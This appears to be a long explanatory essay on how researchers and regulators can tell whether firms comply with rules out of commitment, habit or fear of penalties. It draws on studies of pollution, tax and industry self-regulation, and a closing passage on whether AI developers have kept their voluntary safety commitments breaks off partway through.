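| Equipment or commitment | What the firm does when the equipment wears out | A committed firm replaces it |
| False beliefs or habit | Managers' estimates of the chance of inspection, month by month | Under false beliefs, compliance falls as the estimates fall |
| False beliefs or commitment | Compliance among managers who know that no inspector will come | Only committed managers continue |
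| Habit or commitment | Conduct after new staff or a new production method breaks the routine | A committed firm rebuilds the practice |

The church's letter is a good model for the announcement because it made it clear to members that nobody was checking. But if the announcement itself weakened managers' sense of duty, some committed firms would stop complying too, and the researcher would mistake them for firms that had been slow to notice the checks had ended.

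Researchers could sometimes test the equipment explanation with existing data. Ang and colleagues marked which of the 405 points required a large fixed investment and found that factories were about 2.6 percentage points less likely to comply with those. A direct test would compare compliance on these points after November 2006 with compliance on points that needed daily effort. If compliance had lasted only on the points requiring a large investment, there would be little reason to credit the factories with better habits.

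### Did the pressure change the firm?

Firms that complied last year usually comply this year. Complying may have changed them by leaving them with equipment, skills or a reputation worth protecting. Economists call this state dependence, because present conduct depends on the state that past conduct produced. Alternatively, the same firms may have been inclined to comply all along and would have done so in both years anyway. In 1981 the economist James Heckman set out the general problem of distinguishing these explanations, while studying why people who have worked in the past are more likely to be working now.

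Suppose that half the plants on the river have a 90 per cent chance of complying in any year, the other half have a 10 per cent chance, and these chances never change. A plant that complied last year then has an 82 per cent chance of complying this year, and one that violated has an 18 per cent chance. The year-to-year figures would be the same if all the plants were alike, but complying in one year raised a plant's chance of complying in the next to 82 per cent and violating lowered it to 18 per cent.

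Longer histories help a little in separating permanent differences between plants from the effects of past compliance. If the plants differ permanently, one that violated two years ago and complied last year is equally likely to be the good or the bad kind, and its chance of complying this year is 50 per cent. If only last year's conduct matters, the chance is 82 per cent. The two explanations are harder to separate in real firms, because the effects of past compliance may build up over several years and permanent differences may come in many sizes.

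Random pressure separates the two explanations much better. A regulator could pick plants at random, force them to comply for one year and then leave them alone. If each plant's tendency to comply is fixed, compliance in this group returns at once to the 50 per cent average, and persistence, the share of the forced increase that remains, is zero. If complying makes a plant more likely to comply again, 82 per cent comply in the following year and about 70 per cent the year after, so persistence is 64 per cent and then 41 per cent.

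The church tax data show why random selection is necessary. Members who underpaid in 2011 had underpaid in 2.79 of the previous three years on average, and full payers had paid in full in 2.09 of them. People were consistent, but these averages cannot show whether paying had become a habit or whether some members had always been more dutiful. The British audits were random, so fixed differences between taxpayers cannot explain why the audited group reported more for five years. The audits caused the increase, though perhaps mostly by changing what HMRC knew.

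Whether compliant plants were always good or became good through inspection affects how a regulator should treat new plants. If they were always good, inspections achieved little there, and the regulator needs a way to recognise such plants when they open. If inspections made them good, the regulator can release the established plants from inspection but will have to inspect each new one for just as long first.

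## What can firms' wider conduct and stated motives add?

Regulators often cannot remove the pressure on a firm or monitor it secretly. They would not stop inspecting a nuclear power station to see how its operator behaved, and some duties involve nothing that a hidden sensor could measure. Regulators then have to rely on other evidence, namely how a firm treats harms that its legal duties don't cover, what its managers say about why they comply, and what happens inside the firm when a duty conflicts with profit.

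### Harms that nobody measures

Suppose the permits of the two plants on the river limit nitrogen but not a solvent that both plants also discharge. If the first plant treats its water because its managers care about the river, they should want to reduce the solvent too. The second plant gains nothing by reducing it. By measuring the solvent, a researcher could therefore learn something about motive that is not evident from the nitrogen readings.

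In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory behind this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They modelled an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for measured results, the employee puts more effort into the measured tasks and neglects the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging pupils' curiosity. If the unmeasured work matters enough, an employer can do better by paying a fixed wage.

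In regulation, fines take the place of pay. Suppose a plant's engineers have 40 hours a week for pollution control, and each further hour on a pollutant achieves less than the hour before. Let *m* be the weight that managers themselves give to each pollutant, and *f* the extra weight that fines give to nitrogen. In a simple version of the model, engineers divide their time in proportion to the weights, so the hours they spend on the solvent are

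40 × *m* / (*f* + 2*m*).

At a calculating plant, *m* is zero and the engineers ignore the solvent. At a committed plant where *m* is 10, the engineers spend 20 hours on it without fines, but only 8 if fines add a weight of 30 to nitrogen. Strict enforcement of one duty can therefore make a committed plant look more like a calculating one. Serious work on the solvent is good evidence that managers care about the river, but neglect of it is weaker evidence that they don't.

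A plant's work on the solvent is good evidence of internalised compliance only if it costs the plant money and nobody rewards it. If the solvent is expensive, a plant that complies only strategically will also recover and reuse it to save money.

### Just inside the limit, or far below it

A plant that treats its water only because of the limit has no obvious reason to discharge less than the limit allows, so such plants might cluster just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of plants at other levels of discharge and use it to estimate how many would be near the limit anyway. If they estimate 40 plants between 95 and 100 per cent of the limit but find 120, about 80 have probably adjusted either their conduct or their figures.

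Emmanuel Saez found this pattern in American tax returns in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010). Self-employed people's reported incomes clustered where a tax credit for low earners reached its maximum, but employees' incomes did not. Employers report wages separately, so employees have much less freedom to choose what income they report. The clustering may therefore reflect how people reported their income more than how much they worked. Clustering in pollution records may also come from reporting, since the auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just under the limit far more than the independent engineers' readings did.

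Many plants discharge far less than their permits allow. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2007) studied discharges of suspended solids and oxygen-depleting organic waste from 251 large American pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, mills discharged 31 per cent of the solids and 38 per cent of the organic waste that their permits allowed. In a typical month, only about 1 per cent of mills were in breach.

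In the year after a state fined one mill, other mills in that state discharged about 6 per cent less organic waste and 8 per cent less solid matter. Even mills far below their limits responded, though generally by less than mills closer to their limits. This suggests that discharging far less than the law allows, which could easily pass for conscience, is at least partly a response to enforcement. The effect of a fine on other mills almost disappeared when Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines at random among the mills, so a nationwide change that coincided with the fines probably does not explain it.

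A mill that complies only for strategic reasons may still stay well below its limit because it cannot fully control what it discharges. Mills treat their waste with microorganisms that respond to temperature, acidity and many other conditions, often in outdoor tanks. About half of the organic-waste violations came from mills that usually discharged less than half of what they were allowed.

Managers who care only about money may still aim well below a legal discharge limit, and the sensible safety margin depends on how much discharges vary. Suppose the limit is 100 and a plant's monthly discharge follows a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20. Raising the target by one unit saves £100 a month in treatment, and each breach brings an expected fine of £50,000. The plant's total expected costs are lowest with a target of about 57, where the saving from a slightly higher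 target equals the increase in expected fines. If the expected fine per breach doubled, the best target would fall to about 51.

Shimshack and Ward found evidence of such calculations. After a fine, mills at greater risk of accidentally breaching the limit on organic waste reduced that waste by more. This risk also predicted cuts in solids, since the treatment that mills used to guard against organic waste breaches removes both pollutants. A mill's risk of breaching the limit on solids did not clearly predict its response.

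Shared treatment is a problem for the solvent test as well. If the process that removes nitrogen also breaks down the solvent, even a calculating plant will discharge less of both. The researcher should choose a harm that takes separate effort to reduce.

Shimshack and Ward conclude that ordinary economic incentives, rather than altruism, drive changes in how far mills stay below their limits. They did not try to explain why discharges were so low on average. A fine on another mill lowered a mill's discharges by about 2.4% of its limit, but discharges averaged more than 60% below the limit. Customers, neighbours, fear of tighter limits and the managers' own values could each explain part of the remaining gap.

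One way to tell a safety margin from commitment is to see what happens when discharges become easier to control. If new equipment cut the standard deviation in the example from 20 to 5, the calculating plant's best target would rise from 57 to about 86. A plant that had stayed at 57 to protect the river would have no reason to raise its target.

### What managers say

Researchers can also ask people why they comply. In their survey of Danish farmers, Winter and May found that moral and social motives were as influential as calculated ones. They also found that awareness of the rules was critical, so a questionnaire about motives alone would have missed one of the main reasons farmers broke the rules. Coercion by inspectors could backfire, although a formal style of inspection helped up to a point.

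Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, examined how American firms respond to penalties imposed on others. They picked eight serious cases the EPA had announced in 2000 and telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and areas. Only 42 per cent recognised the case from their own industry, although 89 per cent could recall some fine against another company. Sixty-three per cent said that hearing about such penalties had at some time led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their existing programmes, but nearly a third had installed new equipment.

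Thornton and colleagues found no significant link between how likely managers thought punishment was and whether they took these actions, which counts against fear of fines as the explanation. Managers also knew little about penalties, and about two thirds of those who guessed the fine in the case underestimated it roughly tenfold. Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a penalty mostly reminds committed firms to check their routines and reassures them that competitors who cheat will be caught.

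The researchers measured fear indirectly. They asked managers how likely a violator like the one in the case was to be caught, but a manager might rate that risk as high and still see no risk to their own firm. They also compared managers' current beliefs with actions taken at any time in the past, when the same managers may have been more worried.

Shimshack and Ward assume that a fine makes other paper mills think punishment is more likely, but it might just remind their managers to check the tanks. Mills at greater risk of an accident responded more strongly, which fits both explanations, because those mills would also find more to fix when they checked.

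Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey reported by Oregon's environmental regulator, DEQ, only 14 per cent of firms said they had made changes in the previous three years after hearing of its penalties against other firms. When Thornton and colleagues asked whether firms had ever made changes after hearing of penalties against others, 63 per cent said they had. The difference in time period may explain much of the gap.

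Longer interviews give managers more room to explain themselves. For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed 34 chemical and electroplating firms. They first asked managers which improvements they were proud of and why they had made them, and didn't bring up punishment directly until the end. All the electroplaters credited regulation or its enforcement with their industry's improvement. Nearly half mentioned fines or prison when explaining an important measure of their own. Most chemical firms that worried about their reputation had gone well beyond what the law required, to manage risk and keep the public's goodwill. Almost half of all those interviewed also gave moral reasons.

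The electroplaters' admissions that they obey the law because they fear prison are fairly believable, since that motive is unflattering. A claim to care about the river deserves more suspicion because a calculating manager would make it too.

A single stated reason can also cover several motives. In *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) proposed a broader model of how businesses weigh the costs and gains of obeying. Their survey of 999 large Australian businesses covered fines and convictions, as well as economic and social losses and gains such as organisational learning. In their work on mixed motives, they argue that customers, neighbours and regulators can activate any of a firm's motives, and that people often come to hold the values of their trading partners. A manager who says "we comply to protect our reputation" might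 be thinking of an important contract this year, but say the same thing out of sincere belief five years later.

Research on tax gives a stronger reason to distrust what people say about their own compliance. In *The Consequences of Different Strategies for Measuring Tax Evasion Behavior* (1987), Henk Elffers, Russell Weigel and Dick Hessing compared Dutch taxpayers' accounts of their own evasion with what tax officials had found in their returns, and reported almost no match between the two. In a study published the following year, they found that taxpayers' attitudes to evasion predicted what they admitted but not what the officials had found.

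If firms are like these taxpayers, a survey in which managers with strong moral views report better compliance may show only that such managers describe themselves more favourably. The officials' findings were also imperfect, because examiners miss some evasion, as Feinstein's estimates show, and some taxpayers may not have known that they had broken the law. But the errors would have to be large to hide a strong relationship completely.

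One problem with firms' own accounts is that people tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. A reviewer raised this possibility about the 63 per cent of American firms that reported acting in response to other firms' penalties. Thornton and colleagues replied that firms wanting to impress would have claimed more than a review of their programmes. This is a reasonable argument against wild exaggeration, but a review is also the easiest action to claim.

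A list experiment can reduce this problem by hiding individual answers. Half the managers see four reasons for complying and say how many apply to them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "we would probably be caught". If the two groups' averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60 per cent of managers comply partly because they expect to be caught. The method gives an estimate for the whole group but cannot identify any one firm's motive, and it does not help with managers who are mistaken about their own reasons.

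Researchers can also ask managers what they would do in hypothetical situations. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports such a survey of environmental managers at American businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act. The size and likelihood of fines affected their choices equally, and their firms' past penalties and attitudes to the environment also mattered. Scholz's research had found that the size of actual penalties made little difference to workplace safety. Managers may calculate more carefully in a questionnaire than at work.

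### Who can stop a project

Internal records can show what a firm did when a duty cost it money. One electroplating manager in the interviews told his workers, "If we get a fine your raise is gone." This gives the workers a reason to avoid fines rather than pollution itself. A bonus that depended on measured discharges, whether or not an inspector saw the figures, would be better evidence that the firm had internalised the duty.

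The power to stop work is another useful sign. The chemist at the first plant on the river can halt a batch, and an outsider would want to know how often that has happened, what it cost, and whether a senior manager restarted production. If the chemist has never halted a batch, perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps earlier objections had failed and the chemist gave up. Records of objections that managers overruled would help to distinguish these two explanations.

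How a firm treats employees who report problems also matters. A researcher, or an outsider auditing a bank or an AI developer, could follow these employees for two or three years and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because a low number may mean that the firm is well run or that its staff are afraid to use the hotline.

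American prosecutors have to make such judgements when they decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps them tell a working programme from one that exists only on paper. Prosecutors consider whether the programme is well designed, gives its staff enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They can ask, for example, whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. They also consider how a firm treats whistleblowers, a factor the department added in 2024, according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. PubKGroup's *DOJ fraud section publishes criteria evaluating corporate compliance programs* reports that the department's Fraud Section rejected any rigid formula when it published an earlier set of questions.

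Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential* reports that prosecutors still use the 2024 guidance to assess compliance programmes. In March 2026 the department released its first enforcement policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Companies still have to analyse the root causes of misconduct and discipline employees, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy* explains.

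Prosecutors assess a compliance programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide whether to charge the firm. If the programme was weak then but strong later, fear of prosecution probably explains much of the improvement. The new routines may still become learned practice, but it is too early to tell.

The guidance can help expose symbolic adoption, but an effective programme may still be strategic, since a company that fears prosecution has good reason to build one. Because the department publishes its questions, a company can also prepare the records that prosecutors will want to see.

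No one appears to have published a test of how accurately prosecutors judge these programmes. Such a test would need prosecutors' ratings of many firms and independent measures of those firms' later conduct. Prosecutors usually examine a programme only after they suspect an offence, so they see few programmes that prevented offences and few paper programmes at firms that nobody caught.

Even if prosecutors judge compliance programmes fairly well, most of the programmes they approve could exist only on paper. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programmes work, and prosecutors correctly recognise 80 per cent of them but mistake 30 per cent of the other 800 for working ones. They would then approve 160 working programmes and 240 paper ones.

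### The cost of faking each kind of evidence

A costly signal is an action that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would have to give up too much to take it. Stated motives are the least like costly signals, because a calculating manager can claim to care about the river without giving anything up. A history of unflattering answers is more informative, but a firm that knew researchers trusted such answers could learn to give them too.

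Organisational signs cost more to fake, though the cost varies widely. A written policy takes a lawyer a few days, and a compliance officer without authority costs one salary. Stopping a profitable project costs the firm the profit from that project. A calculating firm might therefore let its compliance staff win small disputes and overrule them in large ones. Researchers should look at how much money was at stake in each dispute, as well as how many disputes the compliance staff won.

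Wider conduct is the hardest evidence to fake, because a firm whose plant is monitored by an independent sensor can show lower solvent discharges only by discharging less solvent. The firm could still cut discharges just for the duration of the study. To guard against this, a researcher could choose the pollutant at random from a long list, or test river samples collected and stored before the firm knew that anyone was interested.

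## Do organisations carry out voluntary promises to regulate themselves?

A firm can promise more than the law requires. The owner of one of the plants on the river might pledge to cut the plant's solvent discharges, although its permit doesn't mention solvent. Chemical companies, electricity companies and, more recently, AI developers have made such voluntary commitments. A regulator usually cannot fine a firm for breaking one, so a firm that keeps its promise probably has some other reason to do so, such as its own values or its customers' goodwill, but a firm that breaks its promise also had a reason to make it.

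### Policies for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. A hospital or firm with the expected structure finds it easier to attract money and official approval, whether or not the structure helps with the work. Following every procedure exactly might even hinder the work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by separating their formal structure from their daily work, which they called decoupling. Managers then avoid checking too closely whether the procedures work, and outsiders mostly trust that they do.

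Symbolic adoption is a form of decoupling in which an organisation adopts a policy or pledge but does not follow it. This does not always involve lying, because a managing director may sincerely believe the workforce is following the policy.

Lauren Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, found a similar response to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide what compliance required. Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they created equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. An employer could point to these as signs that it took the law seriously without changing whom it hired. She argued that employers who respond this way help settle what a vague law means in practice. But she thought the offices could still be useful, because their staff might become advocates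 for the law inside the organisation.

A calculating firm can gain from a pledge it doesn't keep. Suppose that publishing a pledge about solvents costs a plant £10,000 a year and brings in £150,000 of goodwill, while keeping the pledge would cost another £200,000. If the plant breaks the pledge, it has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed and losing £500,000, which is an expected loss of £100,000. The plant would therefore gain £40,000 a year from an empty pledge and lose £60,000 from one it kept, so its most profitable choice is to make the pledge and not keep it.

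If the chance of exposure rises to 50 per cent, an empty pledge loses the plant £110,000 and a kept one loses it £60,000, so the plant withdraws its pledge. It would promise and deliver only if the cost of removing the solvent also fell below £140,000. Closer scrutiny may therefore leave fewer pledges but make those that remain more likely to be kept. Anyone who judged progress by counting pledges would think things had got worse.

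### Plants that promised to audit themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations and report what they find. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used the policy to study when firms keep a promise. They took American plants subject to the Clean Air Act that had disclosed a violation and promised to audit themselves, and matched them with similar plants that had not. They compared the two groups' inspection results from 1993 to 2003.

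Plants were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. They were also more likely to keep it if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely.

Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves. Toffel and Short found a similar result in an earlier working paper on the same policy. According to *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* in strategy+business, companies with good records improved after joining and inspectors visited them less, while companies with poor records showed no significant improvement. A plant that has never managed to track its emissions may lack the people to carry out an audit, even if its managers sincerely promise one.

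Plants kept their promises more often under close inspection but less often under threat, although both put pressure on them. Short and Toffel explain the difference by managers' own sense of duty, which some kinds of enforcement support and others undermine. Managers who promise under threat may see the promise as something they gave in exchange for being left alone, much as the Haifa parents may have seen the fine as payment for being late. Routine inspections don't single anyone out. They also cover competitors, so managers who spend money on keeping a promise have less reason to fear that rivals will save money by cheating.

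But plants with no sense of duty could produce the same results. A self-audit lets a plant fix a problem before an inspector finds it, which is more useful where inspectors come often. Threats may also have changed which plants made promises. A plant that promises without being threatened has perhaps already decided to clean up, whereas threats also lead plants that only want leniency to promise. Threatened plants would then do worse even if the threats had not weakened anyone's motives.

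The agency could help to separate these explanations by randomly assigning plants to receive either a threatening letter or a friendly invitation, then comparing all the plants in each group, including those that promised nothing. If threats merely draw in reluctant plants, the threatened group as a whole should do at least as well as the invited group. If it did worse, the threats probably weakened the motives of plants that would otherwise have followed through. If it did better, the result would be harder to interpret, because fear of sanctions might have improved conduct enough to hide any loss of motive.

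Short and Toffel's matching accounts for differences they could measure, such as plants' past records, but not for managers' intentions. A firm that had already hired a capable environmental manager might both make the promise and improve, and the promise would then appear to have caused an improvement that was due to the manager. Plants also entered the study by disclosing a violation, so some of them probably did so in an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway.

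Comparisons between heavily and lightly inspected plants need care too, because frequent inspections produce more data. If promises had halved the share of failed inspections everywhere, a study could detect the fall at plants with twenty inspections each and miss it at plants with three. A statistically significant improvement in only the first group would not show that the two groups had improved by different amounts.

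The outcome also measures only what inspectors recorded, and an inspector who knows that a plant reports its own violations may look less hard for others. The EPA gave such plants with good records what strategy+business calls "inspection holidays". If Short and Toffel are right that promises work best under frequent inspection, this reward makes the promises less effective.

### Who joins, and what joining changes

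Firms that promise to regulate themselves may behave better than other firms because the promise changed them, or because better firms are more likely to make promises. Suppose 90 per cent of inspections are clean at plants that have promised to audit themselves, and 78 per cent at plants that have not. If the figures before the promise were 85 and 75 per cent, 10 points of the 12-point gap already existed. Plants that promised improved by 5 points and the others by 3, so the estimated effect of the promise is 2 points. Some of those 2 points might still come from plants that promised because they had already ordered new filters.

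A large fall in pollution among participants may not show that a voluntary programme worked if everyone else's pollution was falling too. In the early 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 programme asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a dispute over whether it worked. One study credited the programme with significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappeared once they allowed for changes over time.

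In the most thoroughly studied industry programme, the firms that joined were dirtier than those that didn't, so a regulator can't assume that a promise identifies a good firm. If good firms were the ones making promises, a regulator could use promises to decide where to send its inspectors, even if they had no effect on the firms.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to protect its reputation. The industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations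 have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions without saying how large they should be, so a firm might have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the firm had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for falling short of the codes.

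King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the EPA's register of toxic releases for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since the register covers both arsenic and much milder substances. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

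Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these firms had the most to learn from other members, and that membership gave them some protection from critics and lawsuits. They call this protection a "smoke screen", because a common code makes it harder to tell bad firms from good ones.

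Members of Responsible Care improved their relative emissions more slowly than other firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record at other times, the difference was no longer significant. That comparison removes permanent differences between firms, but only firms that joined or left during the study provide evidence about the effect of membership. Few did, since membership rose only from 130 to 160 firms between 1990 and 1996. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm, but better evidence that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

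The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, non-members began to improve faster while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards firms that had not joined, or that members may have reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier by comparison.

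In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They looked to a firm's other plants for an instrument, meaning something that makes the firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has already done some of the required work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member firm for reasons unconnected with Louisiana. The method works only if Dow doesn't also use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

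They also doubted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in earlier years. Plants reported each year's output as a ratio of the previous year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

In one version of their study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size, and in several estimates it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent. Plants in general were then cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase that large would cancel roughly four years of progress. The exact figure seems to depend a good deal on the sample and method, but neither version found that members polluted less on average.

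Responsible Care seems to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. They used instrumental variables for this estimate, and when they instead matched members' plants with similar plants, the figure was only 0.66. The main estimate also assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making firms more likely to join, although such pressure might make managers more careful in general. Both methods indicate that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

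If members did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, they were following the parts of the codes that served their own interests. An explosion can destroy a firm's plant and damage the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions usually do neither. Members may have learned safer practices by sharing advice, but a firm that had internalised the codes would presumably have tried to reduce pollution as well.

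These results cover a period when members did not need outside verification of their claims. The Duke Chronicle quoted a defence of the programme that pointed to a modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification. Outside certification became mandatory for all members from 2005 (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

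Self-regulation had a better reputation in the American nuclear industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who thought the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator and did so twice. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer firms and less competition, so outside enforcement may not explain the whole difference. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check members.

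### Early and late joiners

An average for a whole programme can hide members who kept their promises. In the Climate Challenge (1995 to 2000), American electricity companies voluntarily agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that participants and non-participants did not differ significantly overall in how much they cut emissions, but that companies that joined early cut more than those that joined late.

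For example, suppose that 40 early joiners each cut their emissions by 5 per cent more than they would have otherwise, and 60 late joiners change nothing. The average extra cut across all 100 is 2 per cent, which a study could easily miss if emissions vary widely from year to year. The average may also have hidden differences between members of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that a small group of plants reduced their pollution relative to their size because of the programme, while a much larger group increased it.

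In a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger discuss, some members of a voluntary programme have a purely strategic reason to cut pollution. If the programme fails, the government may impose stricter rules on the whole industry. It can then be worthwhile for some firms to cut pollution, so long as their cuts alone are enough to keep the programme credible, even though firms that do nothing get the same protection.

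This fits the Climate Challenge fairly well. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states than late joiners, so they may have joined early because they had more to fear. Their larger cuts are evidence that they carried out their promises, but weaker evidence that they cared about the climate. Late joiners are easier to interpret, because by the time they join they can see that membership brings credit and that nobody is punishing members who do little.

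### When a ritual becomes practice

An organisation can come to keep a promise that it first made for show. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a formula for dividing up its budget. At first, officials did the calculations for outsiders' benefit but still allocated the money by informal judgement.

To keep up the appearance, however, the agency needed people who could do the calculations. It hired trained staff, many of whom believed in the method. As their numbers and influence grew and older officials left, they put the policy into practice and began to allocate money by the formula, though the leaders who had hired them had not intended this.

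Edelman's equal-opportunity officers could have had the same effect, and so might an environmental manager whom a plant appoints to satisfy a customer. Suppose nobody reads her first reports, but she then learns where the solvent comes from, finds a cheaper way to recover it and trains two operators. Keeping the pledge now costs less, and some people in the plant would object if managers abandoned it. In the earlier sum, *c* has fallen and *m* may have risen, although the managing director's motives have not changed.

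Whether a firm carries out its promise probably depends first on whether it gives the job to someone with the skill and authority to do it. An environmental manager who has no budget and cannot see the discharge figures will not change much, and if she believes in the work she may leave. The wording matters too, because she can hold her colleagues to a pledge to halve solvent discharges within three years much more easily than to a pledge of "continuous improvement".

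Existing skills also seem to help firms keep their promises. King and Lenox cite Nash and Howard, who studied 16 facilities and found that Responsible Care had the most influence where a firm already had some environmental programme. Short and Toffel's results for plants with poor records are consistent with this. Promises may therefore have the most effect on firms that are already partly able to keep them, which makes them less useful for improving the worst firms.

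Outside pressure may have to continue while a firm gradually builds a duty into its routines, as Parker argued. Short and Toffel's evidence from heavily inspected plants is consistent with this. For example, an environmental manager who wants money for new equipment has a better case if an inspector is due next month. If inspections stop before she has the equipment and trained staff, her colleagues may go back to treating the pledge as paperwork.

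Tilcsik's agency shows that an organisation can start carrying out an empty policy, but not how common this is. Researchers have more reason to study an organisation that changed than one whose policy stayed empty. The agency also had less at stake than a business would, because its new staff changed how it divided a budget that it would have spent anyway. The owners of a firm whose pledge costs £200,000 a year can dismiss or overrule staff who believe in it.

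To find out how often firms come to internalise a promise they at first ignored, a researcher could follow several hundred firms that had done nothing a year after making a public promise. The researcher would record whom each firm put in charge, what authority that person had and how often outsiders checked, and then measure the firm's conduct ten years later. An improvement would count as internalised only if it outlasted the checks and the people who first championed the promise.

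## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have made two main rounds of safety promises to governments. The first began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. For example, companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

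The second round came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government, any company without a published safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them.

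Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and some companies that signed in Seoul broke it. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

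### Marks for what companies publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

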